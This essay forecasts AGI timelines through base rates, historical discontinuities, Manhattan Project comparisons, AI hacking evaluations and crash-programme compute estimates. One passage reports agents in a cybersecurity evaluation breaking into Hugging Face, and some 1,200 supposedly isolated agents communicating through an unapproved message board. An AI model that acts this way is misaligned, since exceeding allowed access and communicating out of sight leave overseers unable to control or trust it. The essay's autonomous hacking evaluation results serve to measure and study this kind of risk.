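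Even for someone who rejects those numbers, Davidson's model usefully suggests that decades of failed research are weaker evidence that AGI is far away than people often claim. In the model, 64 failed years lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2036 at 1 per cent must have thought from the outset that it would take many centuries, or must be relying on other evidence.

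### What critics objected to

Later research builds on earlier work, so research is not a series of independent trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, for example. Davidson discusses this objection to the simple model in his reply to two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He built other models in which researchers must solve several problems, sometimes in a fixed order. In these models, the annual chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he gave them the same chance of success over the first century as the simple model, their annual chances came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

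That reply works only if nobody knows how many problems remain. The simple calculation with Laplace's starting point gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If two independent problems are known to have remained unsolved since 1956, the chance falls to 4 per cent, and with three it falls to 0.8 per cent. So someone with good reason to think several separate breakthroughs are missing should expect a much longer wait.

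Reviewers also suggested less favourable reference classes, such as the ancient ambitions of achieving immortality, turning lead cheaply into gold and flying to the Moon. Of these three, people have achieved only the last. Davidson answers that most experts think AGI is feasible, and that human beings prove general intelligence is possible. Goals without such support should start with a lower chance of success and a higher chance of being impossible. This is a good reason to treat AGI differently from alchemy, but it doesn't establish how large the difference should be.

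The method's most serious weakness is how much evidence it excludes. The model uses no information about how close existing systems are to AGI, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out in its explanation of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Davidson had already said this, and thought in 2021 that the omission made his near-term forecasts too high. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

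By 2026 the same omission was making the forecast too low. With 70 failed years and an N of 300, the simple formula gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, for AGI within the next ten years, down from 2.7 per cent in 2020. The forecast fell because the formula counts the six years in between only as failures, even though AI went from producing short passages of text to writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

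### When a base rate expires

Davidson took his figure for mathematical conjectures from AI Impacts, which investigated how long notable conjectures stayed open, without deliberately choosing hard ones. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that rate, it would take almost 120 years for half of a set of open conjectures to be solved. Davidson had better data for this class than for any of his others, but he gave it the least weight because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

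On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each.

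If mathematicians solved 1 in 170 of those 4,000 problems each year, or about 24, the 372 results would represent almost 16 years of work. Some of the results are partial, but even if only half are full solutions, those would represent about eight years.

The two sets of problems differ, however, so this comparison can't measure how much faster mathematics has become. AI Impacts studied notable conjectures, but OpenAI's 4,000 problems may include many that few people had tried to solve. If mathematicians had been solving 1 in 20 of the 4,000 each year, the 372 results would equal less than two years of their work. A fair test would need the rate at which people were solving those same problems before the model attempted them.

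Even so, 1 in 170 is no longer a good guide to how long an open problem will last. The figure comes from a time when a problem had to wait for a human mathematician with the right skills, enough interest and several free months. A company can now try thousands of problems at once. More historical data would give a more precise estimate of the old rate, but it would not make that rate a better guide to the present.

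A base rate is reliable only while the process behind it stays roughly the same. Counting trials by effort instead of years can keep it reliable for longer, since the rate per attempt may hold steady as the number of attempts grows. But that change would not have been enough here, because the new attempts came from a different kind of solver.

### How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

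AI Impacts has also studied sudden advances in many other technologies. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on its search through 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers looked for discontinuities, and measured each one by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same advance:

size of jump in years = progress beyond the trend ÷ earlier progress per year

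They found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years of earlier progress:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, in about 2650 BC
- the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858
- the first transatlantic telegraph, also in 1858, and the second in 1866
- the Paris Gun of 1918, whose shells rose about 25 miles
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York, in 1931
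- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental missile, which Grace dates to 1957 or 1958
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it, in 1987

About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that people suspected of being discontinuous. Averaged over all the years of data, a trend had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a jump in any year.

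Nuclear weapons produced one of the most extreme jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which greatly increased what a single aircraft could destroy. AI Impacts equates this jump with about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its cost estimates are very uncertain.

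The size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed before it. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was speeding up, as the data for British warships suggest.

### A large jump can follow slow work

The 7,000 years measure how far the bomb exceeded earlier explosives, not how quickly anyone built it. Suppose engines have been gaining one unit of power a year. A team that spends 20 years building an engine 200 units ahead of the trend has made a 200-year jump. Another team that gets five units ahead in a month has made only a five-year jump, although it worked far faster.

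Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can look sudden. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. In the 16 years after its first flight, aircraft improved without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have anticipated the jump.

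Fast development can also fail to produce a sudden jump in results. American output of penicillin rose rapidly during the Second World War, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases the drug treated. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and an earlier drug already worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

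Jumps seem to be a warning of further rapid progress. The rate of improvement changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance had risen slowly to about 30 degrees above absolute zero by 1986, then passed 90 in 1987 and reached about 125 by 1988. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

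The search included two trends in AI, and neither had a large jump. AlexNet, a famous image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of theirs. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses smoothly, and both predate the systems that now matter most.

### Did the chain reaction cause the jump?

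Some writers compare AI with a pile of uranium. Adding uranium does little until the pile reaches a critical mass, after which the chain reaction grows far faster than anyone can add material. Similarly, an AI system might become able to improve itself, and then advance much faster than its human designers could improve it.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that people confuse this event, which lasts a fraction of a second inside a single pile, with the jump in explosive power, which is a change in the history of weapons. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, but they had improved slowly for centuries. The bomb was so much stronger because it released energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds, and there is no energy source of intermediate strength in nature. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

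Grace argues that critical mass can explain only a tiny part of the jump. It might explain why nobody first built weak nuclear weapons, which would have made the trend smoother. But the first nuclear explosion came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Even if scientists had spent those years building steadily stronger weapons, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

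This account of why explosives improved so suddenly is convincing, but it does not settle whether AI could speed up its own development. That depends on how much AI systems contribute to AI research, and the history of explosives provides no evidence on that question.

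## How closely does AI development resemble these programmes?

AI development resembles the Manhattan Project in its cost, its dependence on scarce equipment and the rivalry behind it. But AI has no agreed endpoint, many developers work on it at once, customers buy the results along the way, and rivals can match a new system within months. Forecasters who use the bomb's timeline to estimate AI's must choose a start and an end for AI development, and both are open to dispute.

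| Feature | American atomic bomb | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An explosion nobody could mistake | No agreed test for human-level AI |
| Theory at the start | Fission and the chain reaction already understood | No general theory of intelligence |
| Main physical bottleneck | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced computer chips |
| Who does the work | One project under army control | Rival companies in several countries |
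| Secrecy | Strict | Partial, with many methods published |
| Spending | 0.4 per cent of US GDP in the peak year | About 0.3 per cent of a year's US GDP for one proposed computer |
| Useful products along the way | Almost none | Many |
| Time for a rival to match it | Four years | Often less than a year |

### The goal and the theory

Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* argues that the bomb project had five advantages that AI lacked in 2019: well-understood science, a narrow technical problem, experts gathered around one goal, enormous funding and the fear of a Nazi bomb. Of these differences, the narrow problem has held up best, because researchers can't agree on a test for general intelligence even in animals.

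The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- **Effects on the world**, such as outperforming people at most paid work. Nobody can judge this until businesses have widely adopted the system.
- **Inner workings**, such as whether a system really understands cause and effect. Researchers have no reliable way to observe this.
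- **Test scores.** Developers can build systems that do well on a test without being much use outside it.

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI and others saw only a small improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrives. The change could still be harmful, and it could still be fast, just as a town can grow into a city within a few years without anyone being able to say on which day it became one.

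Martin and Halina's point about theory has held up less well. They argued that the bomb project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment. This makes the bomb sound easier than it was, since Los Alamos had to abandon its first plutonium design in July 1944. AI has also advanced a long way without such a theory. Developers train large systems on data and then test what they can do.

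A lack of theory matters less when attempts are cheap and anyone can quickly check the results. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, imagine six mathematicians who spend a year and about $1 million on one promising idea. They estimate that AI systems could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. At those prices, an AI attempt would be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's. But this reasoning applies only to problems with a quick test of success, which AGI lacks.

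Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, draw a more alarming conclusion from the same gap in theory. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, a company could produce a system far more capable than any person before anyone knew how to control its goals. They do not claim to know when this will happen.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that capability differs from power. Capability is a system's ability to solve problems, and power is its freedom to act on the world, which people can choose to restrict. Those restrictions are harder to enforce than they sound. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200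 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board.

### Chips, experts and secrets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that some of the world's most powerful companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". It compares AI chips to uranium, because a state that controls the supply can limit who builds the most advanced systems.

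In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons are very hard to build without enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques of AI are public and other states can match the leading systems within months.

The two sides are mostly describing different steps. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Control over chips can therefore affect who reaches a capability first without keeping others from it for long. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, whereas the Soviet Union took four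 years to match the American atomic bomb. The gap between open and leading models later narrowed, though the institute warned that open models might not keep up with the larger advances of 2026.

Martin and Halina also point out that the United States could gather refugee scientists and its own physicists around a single military goal. AI researchers work for competing businesses, and few would agree to work at a remote government laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan add that hundreds of thousands of specialists work in the private sector, too many to keep a secret.

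The contrast in secrecy is real but easy to overstate. Ord lists several important nuclear findings that scientists published, including French measurements of the neutrons from fission in April 1939 and an American paper on neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Some of the rivals who would have benefited most do not seem to have noticed them. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a long account of the project, partly to make clear what had to stay secret.

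Competition between companies slows AI development by spreading experts across teams that repeat one another's work, but it also speeds it up by letting the field pursue several approaches at once without anyone having to plan them. These approaches are less independent than the number of companies suggests, because most leading developers use similar methods and the same few chip suppliers.

### Money and products

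In 2019 Martin and Halina could say that no AI project came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in modern money. They thought only a wealthy state could spend so much on one technical goal, and probably only in wartime. In 1993, for example, the US Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator when its cost reached $12 billion.

That difference has since disappeared. Generous and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single computer that would cost $100 billion. This is more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in real terms, but less than half as much as a share of economic output. The computer would cost about 0.3 per cent of one year's output in an economy of roughly $31 trillion, while the Manhattan Project cost about 0.75 per cent in total.

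A sponsor would have to spend about $125 billion in a year to equal the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The large technology companies together already spend more than that on data centres. But their total includes rival projects and the cost of serving existing customers, so it is a poor measure of concentrated effort.

Funding for AI has also grown more steadily than funding for the bomb. American spending on the bomb rose sharply only after Groves took charge in September 1942. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. At that rate, spending grows 512-fold in nine years, but no single year stands out as the moment of commitment.

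Products help explain this steady growth. The bomb project had nothing to sell and depended on presidential support until it succeeded. The nuclear-powered aircraft programme also had no sales income when the Air Force lost interest. AI companies can show investors a working product every few months, so their funding does not depend on one distant goal. But customers pay for reliable service on today's tasks, and serving them can pull a company away from research.

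### When did AI's clock start?

Brooks dates the first mathematical models of brain cells to 1943 and the version that resembles today's neural networks to 1960. In 2012 a network with many layers outperformed older methods of labelling images. Other possible starting points are the 1956 Dartmouth project, the 2017 transformer (the network design behind most current language models), and the first very large budgets. The table dates those budgets to 2023 because Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January. The last column adds the time the bomb took from the comparable stage.

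| Starting point for AI | Comparable stage of the bomb | Years to December 2026 | Finish at the bomb's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, model of a brain cell | First idea | 83 | About 1955 |
| 1956, Dartmouth project | First official project | 70 | 1962 |
| 2012, success of deep networks | Key discovery | 14 | 2019 |
| 2017, transformer | Key discovery | 9.5 | Early 2024 |
| 2023, very large budgets | Major commitment | 4 | Late 2025 |

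Every date in the last column has passed. From any of these starting points, AI has either taken longer than the bomb did or already reached the goal, depending on how the goal is defined. If AGI has not arrived, AI is a censored case, meaning the elapsed times are only minimums.

Several of the matches are loose. The Dartmouth workshop resembles a first official project mainly because it was small and early, with a grant of $7,500 compared with the $6,000 the American government first spent on uranium. The dates were also chosen partly in hindsight. Few people in 2017 thought of the transformer as AI's equivalent of fission, and AGI may still need a discovery that nobody has made, in which case the period from that discovery to AGI has not yet begun.

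Hendrycks and colleagues' analogy with the atomic bomb gives two very different finish dates for AI. They loosely compare AI's present stage with the period that began with Szilard's idea in 1933, but their talk of AI Manhattan Projects suggests that the present is more like 1942. Counting from their 2025 paper, the first comparison gives a finish in about 2037 and the second in about 2028.

### A dangerous capability that arrived by degrees

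AI has no equivalent of the Trinity test, so its dangerous abilities may become reliable in stages. Hacking is a well-measured example. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help.

One of these, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network in which the designers had planted a 32-step route to full control. They estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the route. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

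In the AI Security Institute's tests for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not solved.

Zero Energy, the third network in the table, was much better defended and had no planted route. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The AI Security Institute expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results.

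| Results published | Network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
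| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would do this much better on The Last Ones by chance almost one time in five. The December result is more reliable, because a model that succeeded less than 78 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

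The cost also fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and $429, while its successor's took 15.4 hours and $168.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, and nobody defended the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access than the designers intended, and that most real company networks are larger. The institute still regards the result as a minimum, because passing a test does not show the most a model can do. The institute cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than the April network, so the two results do not give a rate of progress.

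The institute can, however, estimate the pace of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It measures task length by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length grows 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six tasks in the set take a person eight hours or more.

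Even Mythos Preview was only a small jump by the measure Grace used for sudden advances in technology. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, whereas nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in earlier explosives. But the AI trend was so steep that a few months of ordinary progress could make a serious difference to security.

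No single one of these results marks a first working device either. April 2026 is a reasonable date if one success on a weak network is enough, and December is reasonable if the attack has to work every time on a strong network. A stricter standard would require success against a real organisation with people defending it.

Companies use thresholds instead. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The company first said it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model. By November it had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold. Although the threshold was clearly defined, deciding whether a model had reached it took testing and judgement.

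The start of this capability is as hard to date as the end. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. Every weapons programme in the earlier comparisons had a sponsor who wanted that weapon. A forecaster who waited for someone to commit to building an AI hacker, and then added a few years, would have missed this capability.

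### Fast capability, slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan regard AI as a "normal technology" that will change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. Businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work before a new ability is worth much to them. The need for real-world testing may also slow the technology itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that a self-driving car has to drive on real roads to learn from its failures, and that people may be reluctant to serve as test subjects.

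Brooks reaches similar conclusions from his own experience. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies such as domestic electricity and shipping containers took over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, yet driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco. But he also describes a "gold rush" once a technology works in the laboratory, with major improvements every six months or so. His long time scales are for adoption, so they are compatible with very rapid progress in what AI can do.

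*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that test scores can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt new tools slowly, but objects that Kapoor and Narayanan understate how much AI could change human life. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt, which is a bigger problem than this objection for anyone who relies on slow adoption. They expect better defences to limit the damage. This is possible, but schools, hospitals and power grids would have to install those defences before attackers get the tools.

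The disagreement about analogies is partly about which of these stages to forecast. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal amid long arguments over who should control it. That comparison suits the spread of AI through an economy. Hendrycks and colleagues think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger to national security, for which the bomb is a better analogy.

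Ord is more cautious about the comparison, using the bomb's development only as a source of hints about AI. He notes that AI is not itself a weapon and that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote in 2022. Even if the circumstances matched perfectly, AI development might turn out differently because chance plays a large part in research.

Past programmes offer only hints about the speed of AI, and hints are hard to prove wrong. They are most useful when they point to a mechanism that researchers can look for in AI. The atomic bomb took three years from major commitment to first test. That timescale does not apply to AI, but AI research may also have steps that must be done in sequence, as the bomb project did.

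## How much could a crash programme speed up AI now?

Epoch AI estimates that a crash programme started in mid-2025 might have brought a very large AI training run forward by about two years. A programme started at the end of 2026 would probably gain less time, because private companies already spend on a similar scale. The largest uncertainty is whether AI can take over AI research. Past weapons programmes are little guide to this, because none of their products could do research.

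### Projects that borrow the name

In November 2024 the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other defence work. Groves had sought a similar priority for the bomb in September 1942.

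*An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, an article by a freelance journalist, calls the evidence behind the commission's proposal "threadbare". The goal was also unclear, because the commission's definition of AGI covers both systems that match people and systems that surpass the best human minds at every task, and those could arrive years apart.

The US government's nearest equivalent to a crash programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's main purpose is to use AI for science, not to build AGI. The Energy Department is creating a shared platform of federal data, supercomputers and AI tools, which researchers will use on problems such as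 fusion energy and the power grid. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the US think tank IFP, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26.

The Genesis Mission's funding is small by Manhattan Project standards. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of more than $5 billion from more than 15 agencies. Five billion dollars is about 4 per cent of what one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost today. In October the government announced 12 awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, bringing the total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Eleven companies have also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits,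 including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026).

The Genesis Mission has made mixed progress. After several delays, the Department of Energy showed the platform in a recorded video in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for an office to run the mission, but the House spending bill gave that office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Groves had no such trouble with Congress during the Manhattan Project, when it knew little about what it was funding. The Genesis Mission's leader, Darío Gil, disputes reports that he is diverting other research money to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis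 Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

China has not announced a single AGI project of this kind either. It plans to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among its companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state policy and capital support a strategy of spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy are pushing Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

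Chips are a constraint, and a Chinese crash programme could be short of them however much money it had. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Epoch AI's calculation

A common measure of an AI training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked how large a run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Today that would be about $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's 0.4 per cent, or about $244 billion at Apollo's 0.8 per cent.

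Their calculation uses the Apollo figure:

1. About 80 per cent of the budget, or $195 billion a year, goes on hardware.
2. Each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, buys 22 billion operations per second. The first year's purchases therefore provide 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second.
3. Each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year. Three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or about four times the first year's, which gives 1.7 × 10²².
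4. Chips reach only 40 per cent of their theoretical speed in practice, but less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. The net result is 80 per cent, or 1.4 × 10²².
5. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho also reached an estimate of 3 × 10²⁹ operations by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming that one project took over most of the country's chips. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between their two estimates and is about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3.

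The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years. Counting from Grok 3's release in early 2025, companies would have reached this size in the second half of 2029 without a national project. A project that reached it at the end of 2027 would therefore be nearly two years ahead. A budget at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much computing as one at Apollo's, which at fourfold growth would shorten the lead by only about six months.

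Electricity is a harder problem than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the project would need 27 million H100s or their equivalent, drawing 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Power stations larger than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could use some of the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants already planned for 2027. They seem to assume that a chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed uses only 40 per cent of its maximum power, but such chips generally use much more. By their own wattage figure, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW at full power. Even if every chip had three years of the efficiency gains they expect, the total would be about 14 GW, more than the planned gas plants could supply.

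Before a much larger training run, developers carry out a series of smaller ones to test their methods and find faults. Berg and Ho acknowledge that extra money does little to shorten this series, and suggest that these serial steps are partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Bringing a large run forward by two years would also not bring AI as a whole forward by two years, because progress depends on better methods as well as more chips.

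### Would the estimate still hold?

Berg and Ho's calculation assumed three years of heavy spending from 2025, and no such project began. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but the largest data centre gives a rough idea of how large a run could be. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. At the power per chip that Berg and Ho assumed, and allowing for more efficient chips, that could power between 1 and 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A 100-day run there would reach roughly 10²⁸ operations, a twentieth of their target.

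If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, the record at the end of 2026 is about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 would take a 40-fold increase in one year, which looks infeasible.

The same budget spent from 2027 to 2029 would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, because chips will be cheaper by then. How much time this saved would depend on how fast companies' largest training runs grew without the project. If they continued to grow fourfold a year, they would pass that size before the end of 2029, and the project would save no time. But growth may be slowing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs also grew 2.5-fold a year, the project would be about a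 year ahead of companies.

A government budget would add less than it once did because companies have already committed so much money. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That would fund an Apollo-sized programme for more than three and a half years. More money also cannot immediately produce more chips. The International Energy Agency says shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

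A government could still put rival companies' chips to work on one project. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing without buying more chips. That equals about a year of growth if computing grows fourfold a year, and at least a year and a half if it grows 2.5-fold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, may allow this without nationalising the companies, though lawyers disagree about how far those powers extend. Pooling the chips would leave fewer independent approaches, and companies would have fewer chips to serve the customers who now pay for much of the work.

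### What happens when a developer loses chips?

A new US restriction offers evidence of how losing computing power could slow AI development. Chinese developers had been getting computing power from Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, without importing the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

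If the report is right, computing power strongly affects the pace of development, but more chips might not speed up a well-supplied company by as much. Suppose Moonshot lost three quarters of its computing power. The work that depends on chips would then take four times as long. If that doubled the whole schedule, this work must have taken up only a third of the original schedule, so even unlimited chips could have made Moonshot at most 1.5 times as fast. If Moonshot lost only half its computing power, a doubled schedule would mean that nearly all its work depended on chips. The report does not give the size of the loss, so either could be true.

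The loss may also be smaller than Moonshot fears. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips are already in Chinese hands.

### AI that does the research

Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system might help design its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats this as central to the debate over chip controls. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI systems that take over programming lead to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also worked on the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

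Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument in terms of the return to research effort, or r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but the easiest improvements run out. r determines which effect is stronger.

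If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to supply it. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
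| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
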